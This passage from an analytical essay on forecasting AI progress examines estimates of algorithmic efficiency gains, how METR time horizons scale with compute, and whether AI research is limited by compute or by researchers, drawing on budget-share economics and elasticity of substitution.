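| Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | Regression on compute, date and developer, 2022–2025 | about 3.5x | none given |
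| Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Pooled estimates, mainly of the cost of running models | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |

### Catching up and moving ahead

Much of the disagreement comes from combining progress in matching known capabilities with progress in reaching new ones. Matching a capability is easier because a follower knows that it is achievable, can copy published methods, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. Tracking the least compute needed for a given capability measures how quickly followers reduce that compute, but forecasting the most advanced models requires knowing how much further the leading developers' compute goes each year. Measuring that directly would mean training a model at current scale with older methods, which developers have little reason to do.

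Mertens and colleagues offer the best illustration because they measure both kinds of progress with one dataset. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to compute, release period and developer. Progress shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5x a year. But the least compute used to reach a low score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. These falls took little more than two years at most, so the annual rates are at least about 6x and 60x. The estimates from this one set of models span most of the published range. For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute.

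The appropriate rate depends on the purpose. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses laws that would restrict training runs above a compute limit, and cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3x to 60x a year. A catch-up rate is appropriate there because the concern is how little compute a later developer would need to reproduce a dangerous capability. To keep pace, the limit would have to fall 27-fold in three years at the lowest rate and 216,000-fold at the highest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead projects the effective compute of leading developers. It combines growth in training compute of about 4x a year with estimates of algorithmic progress of 3x and 6x, which would give 12x or 24x, but uses a cautious 10x. Scher's 60x would be the wrong rate for that calculation because it measures how quickly followers catch up rather than how quickly leaders advance.

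### Choice of models and benchmarks

The model at either end of the trend line can distort a least-compute estimate. If the first model to reach a level used compute wastefully, the next ordinary model looks like a breakthrough. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach 45 points on the index, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month after Grok 4's release with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. That figure is clearly implausible, but the same distortion is harder to notice when it turns an estimate of 5x a year into 15x.

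Even ordinary amounts of wasted compute can distort a comparison between two models. Mertens and colleagues found that, after accounting for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The choice of models can therefore easily affect the result more than a year of algorithmic progress does.

The method selects the lowest compute figure available, so it tends to select underestimates. If an analyst underestimates one model's compute by a factor of three, that model is likely to set the record, whereas an overestimated model usually drops out of the series. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200x a year, largely because the compute figures for two models were wrong. The series also omits OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, because no reliable estimate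 of its training compute exists. Including it would have made the fall in compute less steep.

Benchmark tuning is a problem for both methods because they count any inflation of scores as algorithmic progress. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues checked for tuning by comparing models' performance on benchmarks that major developers advertise with their performance on benchmarks that those developers do not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the advertised benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the gap were real and had opened over two years, removing it would lower their central estimate from 6x to about 4x.

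### Compute after pre-training

Recent estimates use the scores of finished models, which reflect everything developers do after pre-training, but mostly count only pre-training compute. When the later compute is left out, the gains it produced are counted as algorithmic progress. Suppose a model that used 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and another 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning matches an older model that used 10²⁵ FLOP. The actual reduction in compute is a factor of 5, but counting only pre-training gives a factor of 10.

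Scher thinks later training added less than 10% to the compute of most models in the dataset, though Grok 4 is a known exception. If so, this error is small for most of the models. It is probably larger for the leading reasoning models, whose developers disclose little.

Even with perfect accounting, training after pre-training would raise the measured rate. According to estimates that Anson Ho collected for Epoch AI, the first reasoning models improved on some mathematics and science benchmarks by as much as about 10x more training compute would have achieved. Spread over two years, that gain would add a factor of 3.2 a year. Multiplied by the 3x a year from pre-training, this gives 9.5x, close to Ho's best guess. A forecaster who expects 10x a year to continue is therefore assuming that innovations as large as reasoning training will keep arriving at about the same pace.

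Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which a measure of training compute does not count. As a check on the headline rate, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40x a year. But it generated so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to use, so some of the apparent saving had moved from training to use.

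Other studies directly measure the cost of using models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of achieving a given benchmark result has fallen 5x to 10x a year, and attributes about 3x a year to algorithms after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this figure with the eight-month halving time and a 2025 guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three figures are close but only weakly support one another, because the first describes the price of using models, the second describes pre-training, and Amodei's is an informal guess.

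Tadepalli's pooled estimate is 2.5x a year. He gives *The Price of Progress* half the weight because he wants to know how much research AI systems could do with a fixed stock of chips. He then asks whether those systems could keep accelerating AI progress without more chips or human researchers. In his simulations, uncertainty about the yearly rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all his other inputs combined.

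## The compute coefficient and how to estimate it from usage data

The compute coefficient is the percentage change in a measure of AI progress that goes with a 1% change in compute. If 1% more compute goes with a 0.5% longer time horizon, the coefficient is 0.5. Economists call this an elasticity. The phrase "resource-use coefficient" has no standard definition in AI forecasting, but the compute coefficient is its most useful reading. Several different compute coefficients are possible, and their values can differ by a factor of two or more, so forecasters need to say which one they mean.

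### Three coefficients

The fixed-algorithm slope, written γ, applies when a developer uses more training compute and changes nothing else:

γ = proportional change in capability / proportional change in training compute, with the same algorithms

The total ratio, written c, compares two growth rates from the past:

c = growth rate of capability / growth rate of research compute

Both growth rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that grows 3.5x a year has a growth rate of ln 3.5, or 1.25. The total ratio is normally larger than the fixed-algorithm slope, because developers also found better algorithms over the same years. Using the total ratio attributes all the gains from those algorithms to compute, which is correct only if the algorithms improved because compute grew.

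The research exponent is the weight of experiment compute, relative to researchers' labour, in producing better algorithms rather than in capability. With an exponent of 0.3, a developer that doubles its experiment compute without hiring anyone multiplies its total research input by 2^0.3, an increase of about 23%.

A company deciding whether to train its current design with ten times more compute needs the fixed-algorithm slope. An analyst estimating how several years of slower chip supply would affect AI progress needs either the total ratio or both the fixed-algorithm slope and a theory of how algorithms improve.

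### From effective compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues derive the total ratio from the fixed-algorithm slope, using two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is METR's 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier that converts training compute to effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The equation says that only the product matters, so doubling A has the same effect on the horizon as doubling C.

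The second equation, a law of motion for algorithms, comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on how research drives economic growth:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which the multiplier A rises, and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ determines how much more experiment compute raises that speed. Doubling experiment compute doubles the speed if λ is 1 and raises it by 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the multiplier's proportional growth rate, which is A^(−β) × E^λ up to a constant. If β is 1, a developer whose algorithms are twice as good as another's gets half the growth rate from the same experiment compute.

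The second equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only input that limits the discovery of better algorithms. They make this assumption because they find it plausible and it keeps the mathematics simple. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems take over the research and progress accelerates without more chips. In their model, a developer whose experiment compute stopped growing would find improvements more and more slowly, no matter how many researchers it had.

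The derivation starts from growth rates. Since the horizon depends only on A × C,

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The next step is to find how fast A grows when experiment compute grows steadily. Its growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E^λ is rising faster than A^β, the growth of A speeds up, and if it is rising more slowly, the growth of A slows down. The two therefore come into balance, with β times the growth of A equal to λ times the growth of E:

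growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months. Near the balance point, the half-life is ln 2 / (λ × the logarithmic growth rate of E). If experiment compute grows 3.5x a year and λ is 1, that is about 6.6 months. If the logarithmic growth rate halved, the half-life would double to about 13 months. Algorithmic progress would then keep some of its earlier pace for a year or two after a slowdown began, a lag that the forecasts leave out.

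The last step assumes that training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, so that both grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting the growth of A into the earlier equation gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

and therefore

c = γ × (1 + λ/β)

Inside the brackets, the 1 is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect of compute on algorithms.

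The formula holds if the shares of research compute used for experiments and training stay constant, or if the share for experiments equals λ/β times the share for training. Whitfill and colleagues find both conditions plausible, but their preferred value of λ/β is close to 1, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and about 10% for final training runs. The second condition therefore fails for OpenAI in 2024, and the formula depends on constant shares. For example, if training compute starts at a tenth of research compute and grows 2.5x a year while research compute grows 3.5x, and λ/β is 1, the horizon grows about 12% more slowly, in logarithmic terms, than the formula predicts.

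### Why the slope should be constant

The total ratio is useful for forecasting only if it stays the same from year to year. Whitfill and colleagues argue that it does from two observations: between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon grew at a steady rate, and so did research compute. For the first, METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity at a finite date. If both growth rates are constant and λ/β is too, then γ must also have been constant while effective compute rose by many orders of magnitude. The only function with that property is a power law:

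Y = constant × (A × C)^γ

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple reason to expect a power law between compute and an AI's horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Suppose a task has n steps, the AI gets each step wrong with probability ε, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is (1 − ε)^n, which equals 50% when n is about 0.69/ε. An AI that errs on 1% of steps can complete tasks of about 69 steps half the time, and one that errs on 0.1% can complete tasks ten times as long. If the error per step falls as a power of compute, as prediction error does, the horizon rises as the same power.

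The explanation is too simple to be conclusive. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, two tasks of the same length would be about equally hard. GPT-5's mixed record on tasks near its horizon contradicts this. Agents can also notice and correct their own mistakes, which changes how errors relate to task length.

### A worked example

A horizon that doubles every 7 months grows by 2^(12/7), or 3.3x a year, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19. Suppose research compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3.5x a year, a rate of 1.25. The total ratio is

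c = 1.19 / 1.25 = 0.95

Training compute and algorithms together raise effective compute at a rate of 2.51, so the fixed-algorithm slope is

γ = 1.19 / 2.51 = 0.47

Since algorithms improve as fast as experiment compute grows, λ/β is 1, and the total ratio is twice the slope.

With these values, ten times more training compute with the same algorithms multiplies the horizon by 10^0.47, or about 3. A developer that keeps all its research compute at ten times what it would otherwise have been eventually gets a ninefold increase. Larger training runs provide a factor of 3 immediately, and the additional experiments provide another factor of 3 over the following years by producing better algorithms.

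Suppose that growth in research compute halves in logarithmic terms, from 3.5x to 1.9x a year. The total ratio implies that horizon growth also halves, so the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14. If algorithms kept improving at 3.5x a year regardless, the doubling time would rise only to 9.3 months. Past data fit both cases equally well, because compute growth has not yet slowed.

The results also depend on the share of past progress that came from algorithms, which is half in this example. Tadepalli uses a central value of 46%, with a range of 31% to 71%. If the total ratio stays at 0.95, that range gives a fixed-algorithm slope between 0.27 and 0.65, so ten times more training compute would multiply the horizon by 1.9 to 4.5.

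### Estimating the coefficients from data

An outsider can estimate the total ratio, c, without knowing anything about algorithms. They need a yearly series of research compute and a series of time horizons, preferably from the same company. Fitting a straight line to each series on a logarithmic scale gives two growth rates, and c is their ratio. Whitfill and colleagues did this for OpenAI, the developer with the longest record of both. The two lines had almost the same slope, so c was about 1.

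The estimate is fragile because it is so simple. Its figures for OpenAI's research compute come from tax returns and Epoch AI's data, and Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the company spent nothing on serving users in 2018 and 2022. The choice of compute series affects the estimate more than these details do. With the training compute of leading language models, which has grown about 5x a year, the same 7-month doubling time would give a ratio of 0.74.

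Estimating the fixed-algorithm slope requires a family of models that share one recipe but differ in training compute. If F is a power law, the family's horizons should form a straight line when plotted against training compute on log-log axes, and a better recipe should raise the line without changing its slope.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this prediction on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. This gave 30 data points, each for one model on one set of tasks. They fitted a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, but a single slope for all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels (an R² of 0.906), where 100% would mean perfectly straight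 and parallel lines.

The points levelled off somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same texts, so the larger models had less data for their size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used Chinchilla, a published scaling law that predicts a model's error from its parameters and training tokens. They replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have achieved the same predicted error with the best balance of parameters and tokens. The R² rose to 0.949, and the slope was about 0.45.

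This is fairly good evidence that the slope was roughly constant over the four orders of magnitude covered. It is weaker evidence than 30 points would normally provide, because the points come from only two recipes, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. However, Ho and colleagues, using combined benchmark scores, found a much steeper slope for Llama 2 than for Llama 3.1. Each of those slopes is based on only a few models and is not corrected for training data, so they may differ for the same reason that the curve levelled off. Both families in the test also predate the widespread use of reasoning training, and the slope may be different for models that learned mainly from attempting tasks.

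With an estimate of the slope, the growth equation can be turned round to measure algorithmic progress:

growth of A = (growth of Y / γ) − growth of C

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to all the non-Chinese models for which they had a time horizon and an estimate of training compute. They got 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9x to 37x. The central value is close to the 3x a year that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training, although the new estimate also covers later stages of training. The upper end is so high because the calculation divides by a small slope, so a modest error in the slope becomes a large error in the result.

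### The projection from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast multiplies the total ratio by the expected growth of research compute. They used OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, reported by the technology news site *The Information* in September 2025. They assumed that the compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate and that growth after 2030 would match that of the last projected year. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

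With the slowdown, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The delay is longer for the harder target because more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period. For example, suppose growth drops to a third of its earlier rate at the start of 2028. A milestone that was due six months after the slowdown began now takes 18 months, a delay of one year. A milestone that was due two years after it began now takes six years, a delay of four. The delay therefore depends heavily on how far AI has come when the slowdown begins.

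### What the steady trends cannot establish

A constant ratio between two growth rates does not show that one causes the other. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6x a year, and dividing the growth rate of the time horizon by that of the staff gives a "staff coefficient" of 2.5. An analyst could use this coefficient to forecast time horizons from hiring plans. It would fit past data about as well as the compute coefficient does, and so would a coefficient for anything else that grew steadily from 2019 to 2025.

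The comparison within model families answers part of this objection. The Llama 3.1 models have the same recipe and release date, so neither staff growth nor the passing of time can explain why the larger ones do better. That supports a causal effect of training compute, which accounts for about half of past horizon growth in the worked example. The other half came from algorithms, and the comparison provides no evidence on whether compute produced those algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that it did.

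They checked how much the assumption matters. When they added human researchers to the model and let staff keep growing at 1.6x a year, halving the growth of compute lowered the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because compute has grown so much faster than staff. It would be larger if AI systems were adding research labour quickly. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks this is already happening. Davidson also thinks that a recent speed-up of about 2x from added labour rules out the strongest claims that compute alone limits research.

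The slope may also flatten as models improve. Whitfill and colleagues repeated their fit with a curve that could bend, and the R² rose from 0.949 to 0.972, with the slope falling as compute increased. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, so the improvement is only weak evidence of bending. Under the curved fit, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years in the main projection to seven, because each doubling of the horizon takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before.

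The unit of measurement can also change the shape of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian showed that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI systems, so the slope should look steep in that range and shallower after it. Leading models crossed most of this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, so a slope estimated from those years alone would probably be too high.

### Horizons that grew faster than compute

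The strongest evidence against a constant total ratio comes from *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, which points out that time horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 without a comparable increase in the growth of compute. Horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in those years, or grew roughly 10x a year. After two years at that pace, they are about ten times longer than they would have been under the 7-month doubling trend. The post concludes that capability depends less on compute than Whitfill and colleagues' work suggests, because companies can discover methods that greatly improve models while using a fraction of total training compute.

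METR's own estimates, which Tadepalli cites, show a milder acceleration. On its revised set of tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). The two intervals do not quite overlap. The table shows the total ratio each doubling time implies if research compute grew 3.5x a year throughout.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth of horizon per year | Total ratio | Source of doubling time |
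|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original tasks | 7 months | 3.3x | 0.95 | Whitfill and colleagues |
| 2019–2025, revised tasks | 196 days | 3.6x | 1.03 | Tadepalli |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9x | 1.54 | Tadepalli |
| 2024–2025 | 3.5 months | 10.8x | 1.90 | *METR Time Horizons* |
| Late 2026 | 3.6 months | 10.1x | 1.84 | Faisal |

Measurement problems explain little of this. METR (2026) says its revised tasks slightly changed the quantity it estimates, but the long-run doubling time hardly moved. The modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had inflated recent horizons more than earlier ones, which exaggerated the growth rate. But a 20% reduction in horizons, spread over two years, would lower annual logarithmic growth by only about 5%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses other benchmarks, also began rising about twice as fast in 2024.

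It is less clear how long the faster pace lasted. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon seemed to stall after GPT-4, jump with the first reasoning models, and then return to its earlier slope. If so, the fast growth in the 50% horizon partly reflects noise or a one-time gain. The post's author wanted more data before accepting this conclusion. In explaining its method, METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar.

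In Whitfill and colleagues' framework, faster algorithmic progress could explain the acceleration. With a slope of 0.47 and compute growing 3.5x a year, a horizon that doubles every 131 days requires algorithms to improve about 17x a year, up from 3.5x. That rate is high but within the published range for recent years. Growth in experiment compute did not speed up to match, so the improvement would have to come from something the second equation leaves out, such as more research labour or an unusually productive idea.

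Another possible explanation is a steeper slope. *METR Time Horizons* mentions that effective compute was also growing by about 10x a year, the same rate as the horizon, which would mean a fixed-algorithm slope of about 1, though its author suspects the match is a coincidence. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the slope has doubled, a larger training run improves capabilities far more than it used to, and a compute slowdown would reduce progress more in absolute terms. If a new idea raised the growth of A, the slope is unchanged and the speed-up may fade once developers have exploited the idea.

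Reinforcement learning fits the second explanation well, and it shows how compute for one part of training can grow much faster than the total. Suppose a developer gives 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning, and two years later gives it half. If total training compute grew 3.5x a year, or about 12x over the two years, the compute for reinforcement learning grew about 600x. The developer can get a large improvement from that without increasing total compute any faster. It can't do this again, because a share of 50% can at most double. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, unless AI systems had begun to speed up research enough to compensate.

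### The projection against the horizons of late 2026

The slower trend had not returned by November 2026. OpenAI's planned compute stayed near its historical trend until 2028, so Whitfill and colleagues' projection implied a doubling time of about 7 months for this period. At that rate, the horizon would grow from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025 to about 10 hours by November 2026. According to Faisal's account of METR's latest results, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is four times the projected length, and it was reached about 14 months early.

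Some of that gap could come from error in the data, since the longer tasks in Kinniment and colleagues' update rely mostly on estimated human times. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3. If an error that large inflated GPT-6 Astra's measured horizon but not GPT-5's, Astra's true horizon would be about 17 hours, still well above the projected 10.

Other forecasters who started from the long-run trend also guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record with about 5 hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, scored about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours because so few long tasks were available. A horizon of a 40-hour working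 week by November would reach her 80th percentile a month before the end of the year.

Growth in OpenAI's compute does not explain the discrepancy. Its projected research spending rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in a year, and chips improved about 1.5x per dollar, which together suggest that its research compute grew 2.7x. With a total ratio of 0.95, the horizon should have doubled every 9 months, more slowly than the old trend.

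The result changes the projected dates substantially. A working month is about 170 hours, roughly two doublings beyond a working week. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach the one-month horizon in mid-2027. Even if growth immediately returned to the 7-month pace, AI would reach it in early 2028, about when OpenAI's compute growth was expected to slow. The projected delay from 2029 to 2033 therefore largely disappears at 50% reliability, because AI would reach the milestone before the slowdown could affect it. The slowdown could still delay longer horizons and milestones that require higher reliability.

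The claim that a compute slowdown would slow progress remains untested, because compute growth has not yet fallen far enough. But the assumption that the total ratio stays constant while compute grows steadily has failed. A forecaster who halves the logarithmic growth rate of research compute, starting from 3.5x a year, gets a doubling time of 14 months with the ratio from 2019–2025 and about 7 months with the ratio from late 2026, so the choice of ratio matters as much as the halving.

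Both ratios also apply only to tasks like METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's use in their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant gap would not change the total ratio, because it would affect the horizon's level but not its growth. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's chart. Four months is a short period, and his comparison uses extrapolated horizons instead of METR's measurements. If the difference persists, the total ratio for real research work is lower than any in the table, and the same growth in compute produces less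 progress there than on benchmarks.

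## Compute and researchers as inputs to better algorithms

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast uses a law of motion in which experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms. But developers also pay people to think of ideas, write code and interpret results. If those people can make up for missing compute, a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress less, and a large supply of AI researchers could speed it up without more chips.

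### Why ideas need testing

Researchers can't reliably predict from theory whether a change to a model's design or training data will help, so they train models with and without the change and compare them. Testing on small models takes less compute but can mislead. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small-scale tests can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. Training on human feedback and training models to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2, yet both became very important for larger models.

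Other improvements need chips but very little arithmetic. If a researcher finds a faster way to do the same calculation, the resulting model is identical, so the researcher doesn't have to train one to the end to test the method. A short run is enough, though it may need many chips at once.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute successful algorithmic ideas have taken. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, leading open models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each one, he added up the operations in all the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware. The transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of what Meta later used to train Llama 3.1 405B, on a machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of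 FLOP, though one of these, ZeRO, a method for training a model across many chips, required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

For the innovations that needed substantial arithmetic, the FLOP used grew 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.4x). Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were also spending more.

About half of these innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the FLOP OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that neither compute caps nor export controls on chips are likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically on their own. A fixed cap would become more restrictive over time. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that use substantial arithmetic will need about 10²⁴ FLOP. Even 10²⁴ FLOP is 10 to 100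 times less than developers used to train leading models in 2025.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later testing at larger scale, which could add an enormous amount of compute. OpenAI's experiments in 2024 cost about $4.5 billion, which buys 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation. That is 50 million times the compute the transformer took. If developers need most of that compute to find out which ideas to trust, a cap would slow them much more than the catalogue suggests. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations may represent much more or less than half of the progress. However, researchers under a cap would use less compute by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

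### Adding researchers to the law of motion

To include researchers, the law of motion needs a combined research input, R, in place of experiment compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

As before, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much additional research speeds up discovery. R depends on experiment compute, E, and labour, L. The simplest formula for it is the Cobb-Douglas form:

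R = E^w × L^(1−w)

Here the research exponent w is fixed, so 1% more experiment compute raises R by w% whether compute is scarce or plentiful. Suppose w is 2/3 and a developer gets ten times the labour with the same compute. R then rises by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. With a hundred times the labour it rises by a factor of about 4.6, and R keeps rising without limit as labour grows.

If λ and β are both 1, the tenfold increase in labour makes algorithms improve 2.2 times as fast at first. The extra speed fades as ideas get harder to find, and the developer's algorithms end up 2.2 times better than they would otherwise have been.

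The constant-elasticity form allows for a hard limit. It adds the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute:

R = (w × E^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

E and L are now multiples of their current levels, and w is the research exponent only at the starting point. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarce eventually limits R. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

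If σ is 0.5, for example, ρ is −1. Ten times the labour gives R = 1 / (2/3 + 1/30), or 1.43. With unlimited labour, the second term in the brackets disappears and R is 1.5. The table shows the same calculation for other values of σ, with w at 2/3 and compute unchanged.

| Elasticity of substitution | R with 10x labour | R with 100x labour | R with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
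| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 38 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.2 | 4.6 | no limit |
| 2 | 3.0 | 16 | no limit |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of two with ten times the labour, and by a factor of eleven with a hundred times. A forecaster can therefore ignore σ for a modest round of hiring, but not for a company that can run huge numbers of AI researchers.

The limit also depends on the starting weights on compute and labour. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) calculates that with a ρ of −0.2 (a σ of 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up algorithmic progress about 30-fold. That result matches equal weights. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the limit is less than 8-fold.

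### Estimating the research exponent from a budget

Outsiders can't observe the research exponent, but they can approximate it from a developer's spending. Suppose compute takes two-thirds of the research budget and salaries take one-third. Increasing compute by 1% then costs twice as much as increasing labour by 1%. A developer that wants the most research for its money will keep this split only if the extra compute also brings twice the benefit. In the Cobb-Douglas form, the two benefits are w and 1 − w, so

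w / (1 − w) = spending on experiment compute / spending on researchers

This makes w equal to compute's share of the research budget. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this equality holds for any formula in which doubling both inputs doubles R, not only Cobb-Douglas. Outside Cobb-Douglas, however, the share describes only the effect of a small change in compute.

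In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the method to OpenAI's 2024 budget. The company spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute's share was 59%. The share was about 75% when they counted only research staff, included equity in staff pay and used a broader definition of research spending. Their central estimate is 0.67, close to the two-thirds in the examples above.

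Research in general depends much more on labour than OpenAI's research does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites US data in which labour takes about 70% of research and development spending. By the same reasoning, ten times the labour would multiply research input by 5 in a typical laboratory, compared with about 2 at OpenAI.

OpenAI's exponent may be higher still, because the $1 billion probably covers only a narrow category of research compute. Epoch AI's later figures put the company's spending on experiments at $4.5 billion. With the same $700 million of salaries, compute's share would be 87%, and ten times the labour would raise research input by only 1.4x. Including equity would lower compute's share, to 75% if researchers cost OpenAI $1.5 billion in total.

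When Whitfill and colleagues checked how human researchers would affect their forecast, they assigned the 0.67 exponent to labour instead of compute. The mistake makes little difference. With the exponents corrected and research compute growing 3.5x a year, halving compute growth lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 47% instead of 45%.

### When the budget share misleads

The method assumes that a developer can buy as much compute as it wants at the price it pays. In a shortage, extra compute is worth more than its price, so the budget share understates the exponent. For example, if OpenAI would have paid twice the price for more chips in 2024, its $1 billion of compute should count as $2 billion, which raises the share from 59% to 74%. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts in 2026 suggest that the budget share is too low, unless the extra chips were for customers.

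Competition for researchers can cause the opposite error. If a company has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more person, hiring that person costs more than their salary. If the full cost is 1.5 times the salary, OpenAI's 59% falls to 49%. But a company may also pay a star researcher partly to keep them from a competitor, and that part of the salary buys no additional research.

Rising wages also provide a test of the Cobb-Douglas form. When wages double relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising developer whose research follows this form employs half as many researchers per unit of compute, so the shares of its budget spent on each stay the same. If the shares change as relative prices change, σ is probably not 1.

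The method also assumes that spending pays for research in the same period. Developers sign contracts for compute years ahead, based on what they expect to need. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. That would last 20 years at the company's recent pace, which You's estimate puts at close to $40 billion a year. An analyst who counted these commitments as current research spending would get an exponent close to 1. Even actual spending is misleading if old contracts have left a company with more or fewer chips than its researchers can use well. Cunningham and colleagues defend budget shares by arguing that they reveal what a company believes each input is worth, even if it doesn't optimise perfectly. This argument is less convincing when the company decided on its compute two years earlier.

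AI agents blur the line between compute and labour. They do researchers' work, so the compute that runs them should count as labour. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents used a fifth of the compute in a budget that was two-thirds compute, the exponent on research compute would be 0.53 instead of 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much developers spend on such agents.

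### Opposite answers from the same companies

A single year's budget gives no information about σ. To estimate it, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024.

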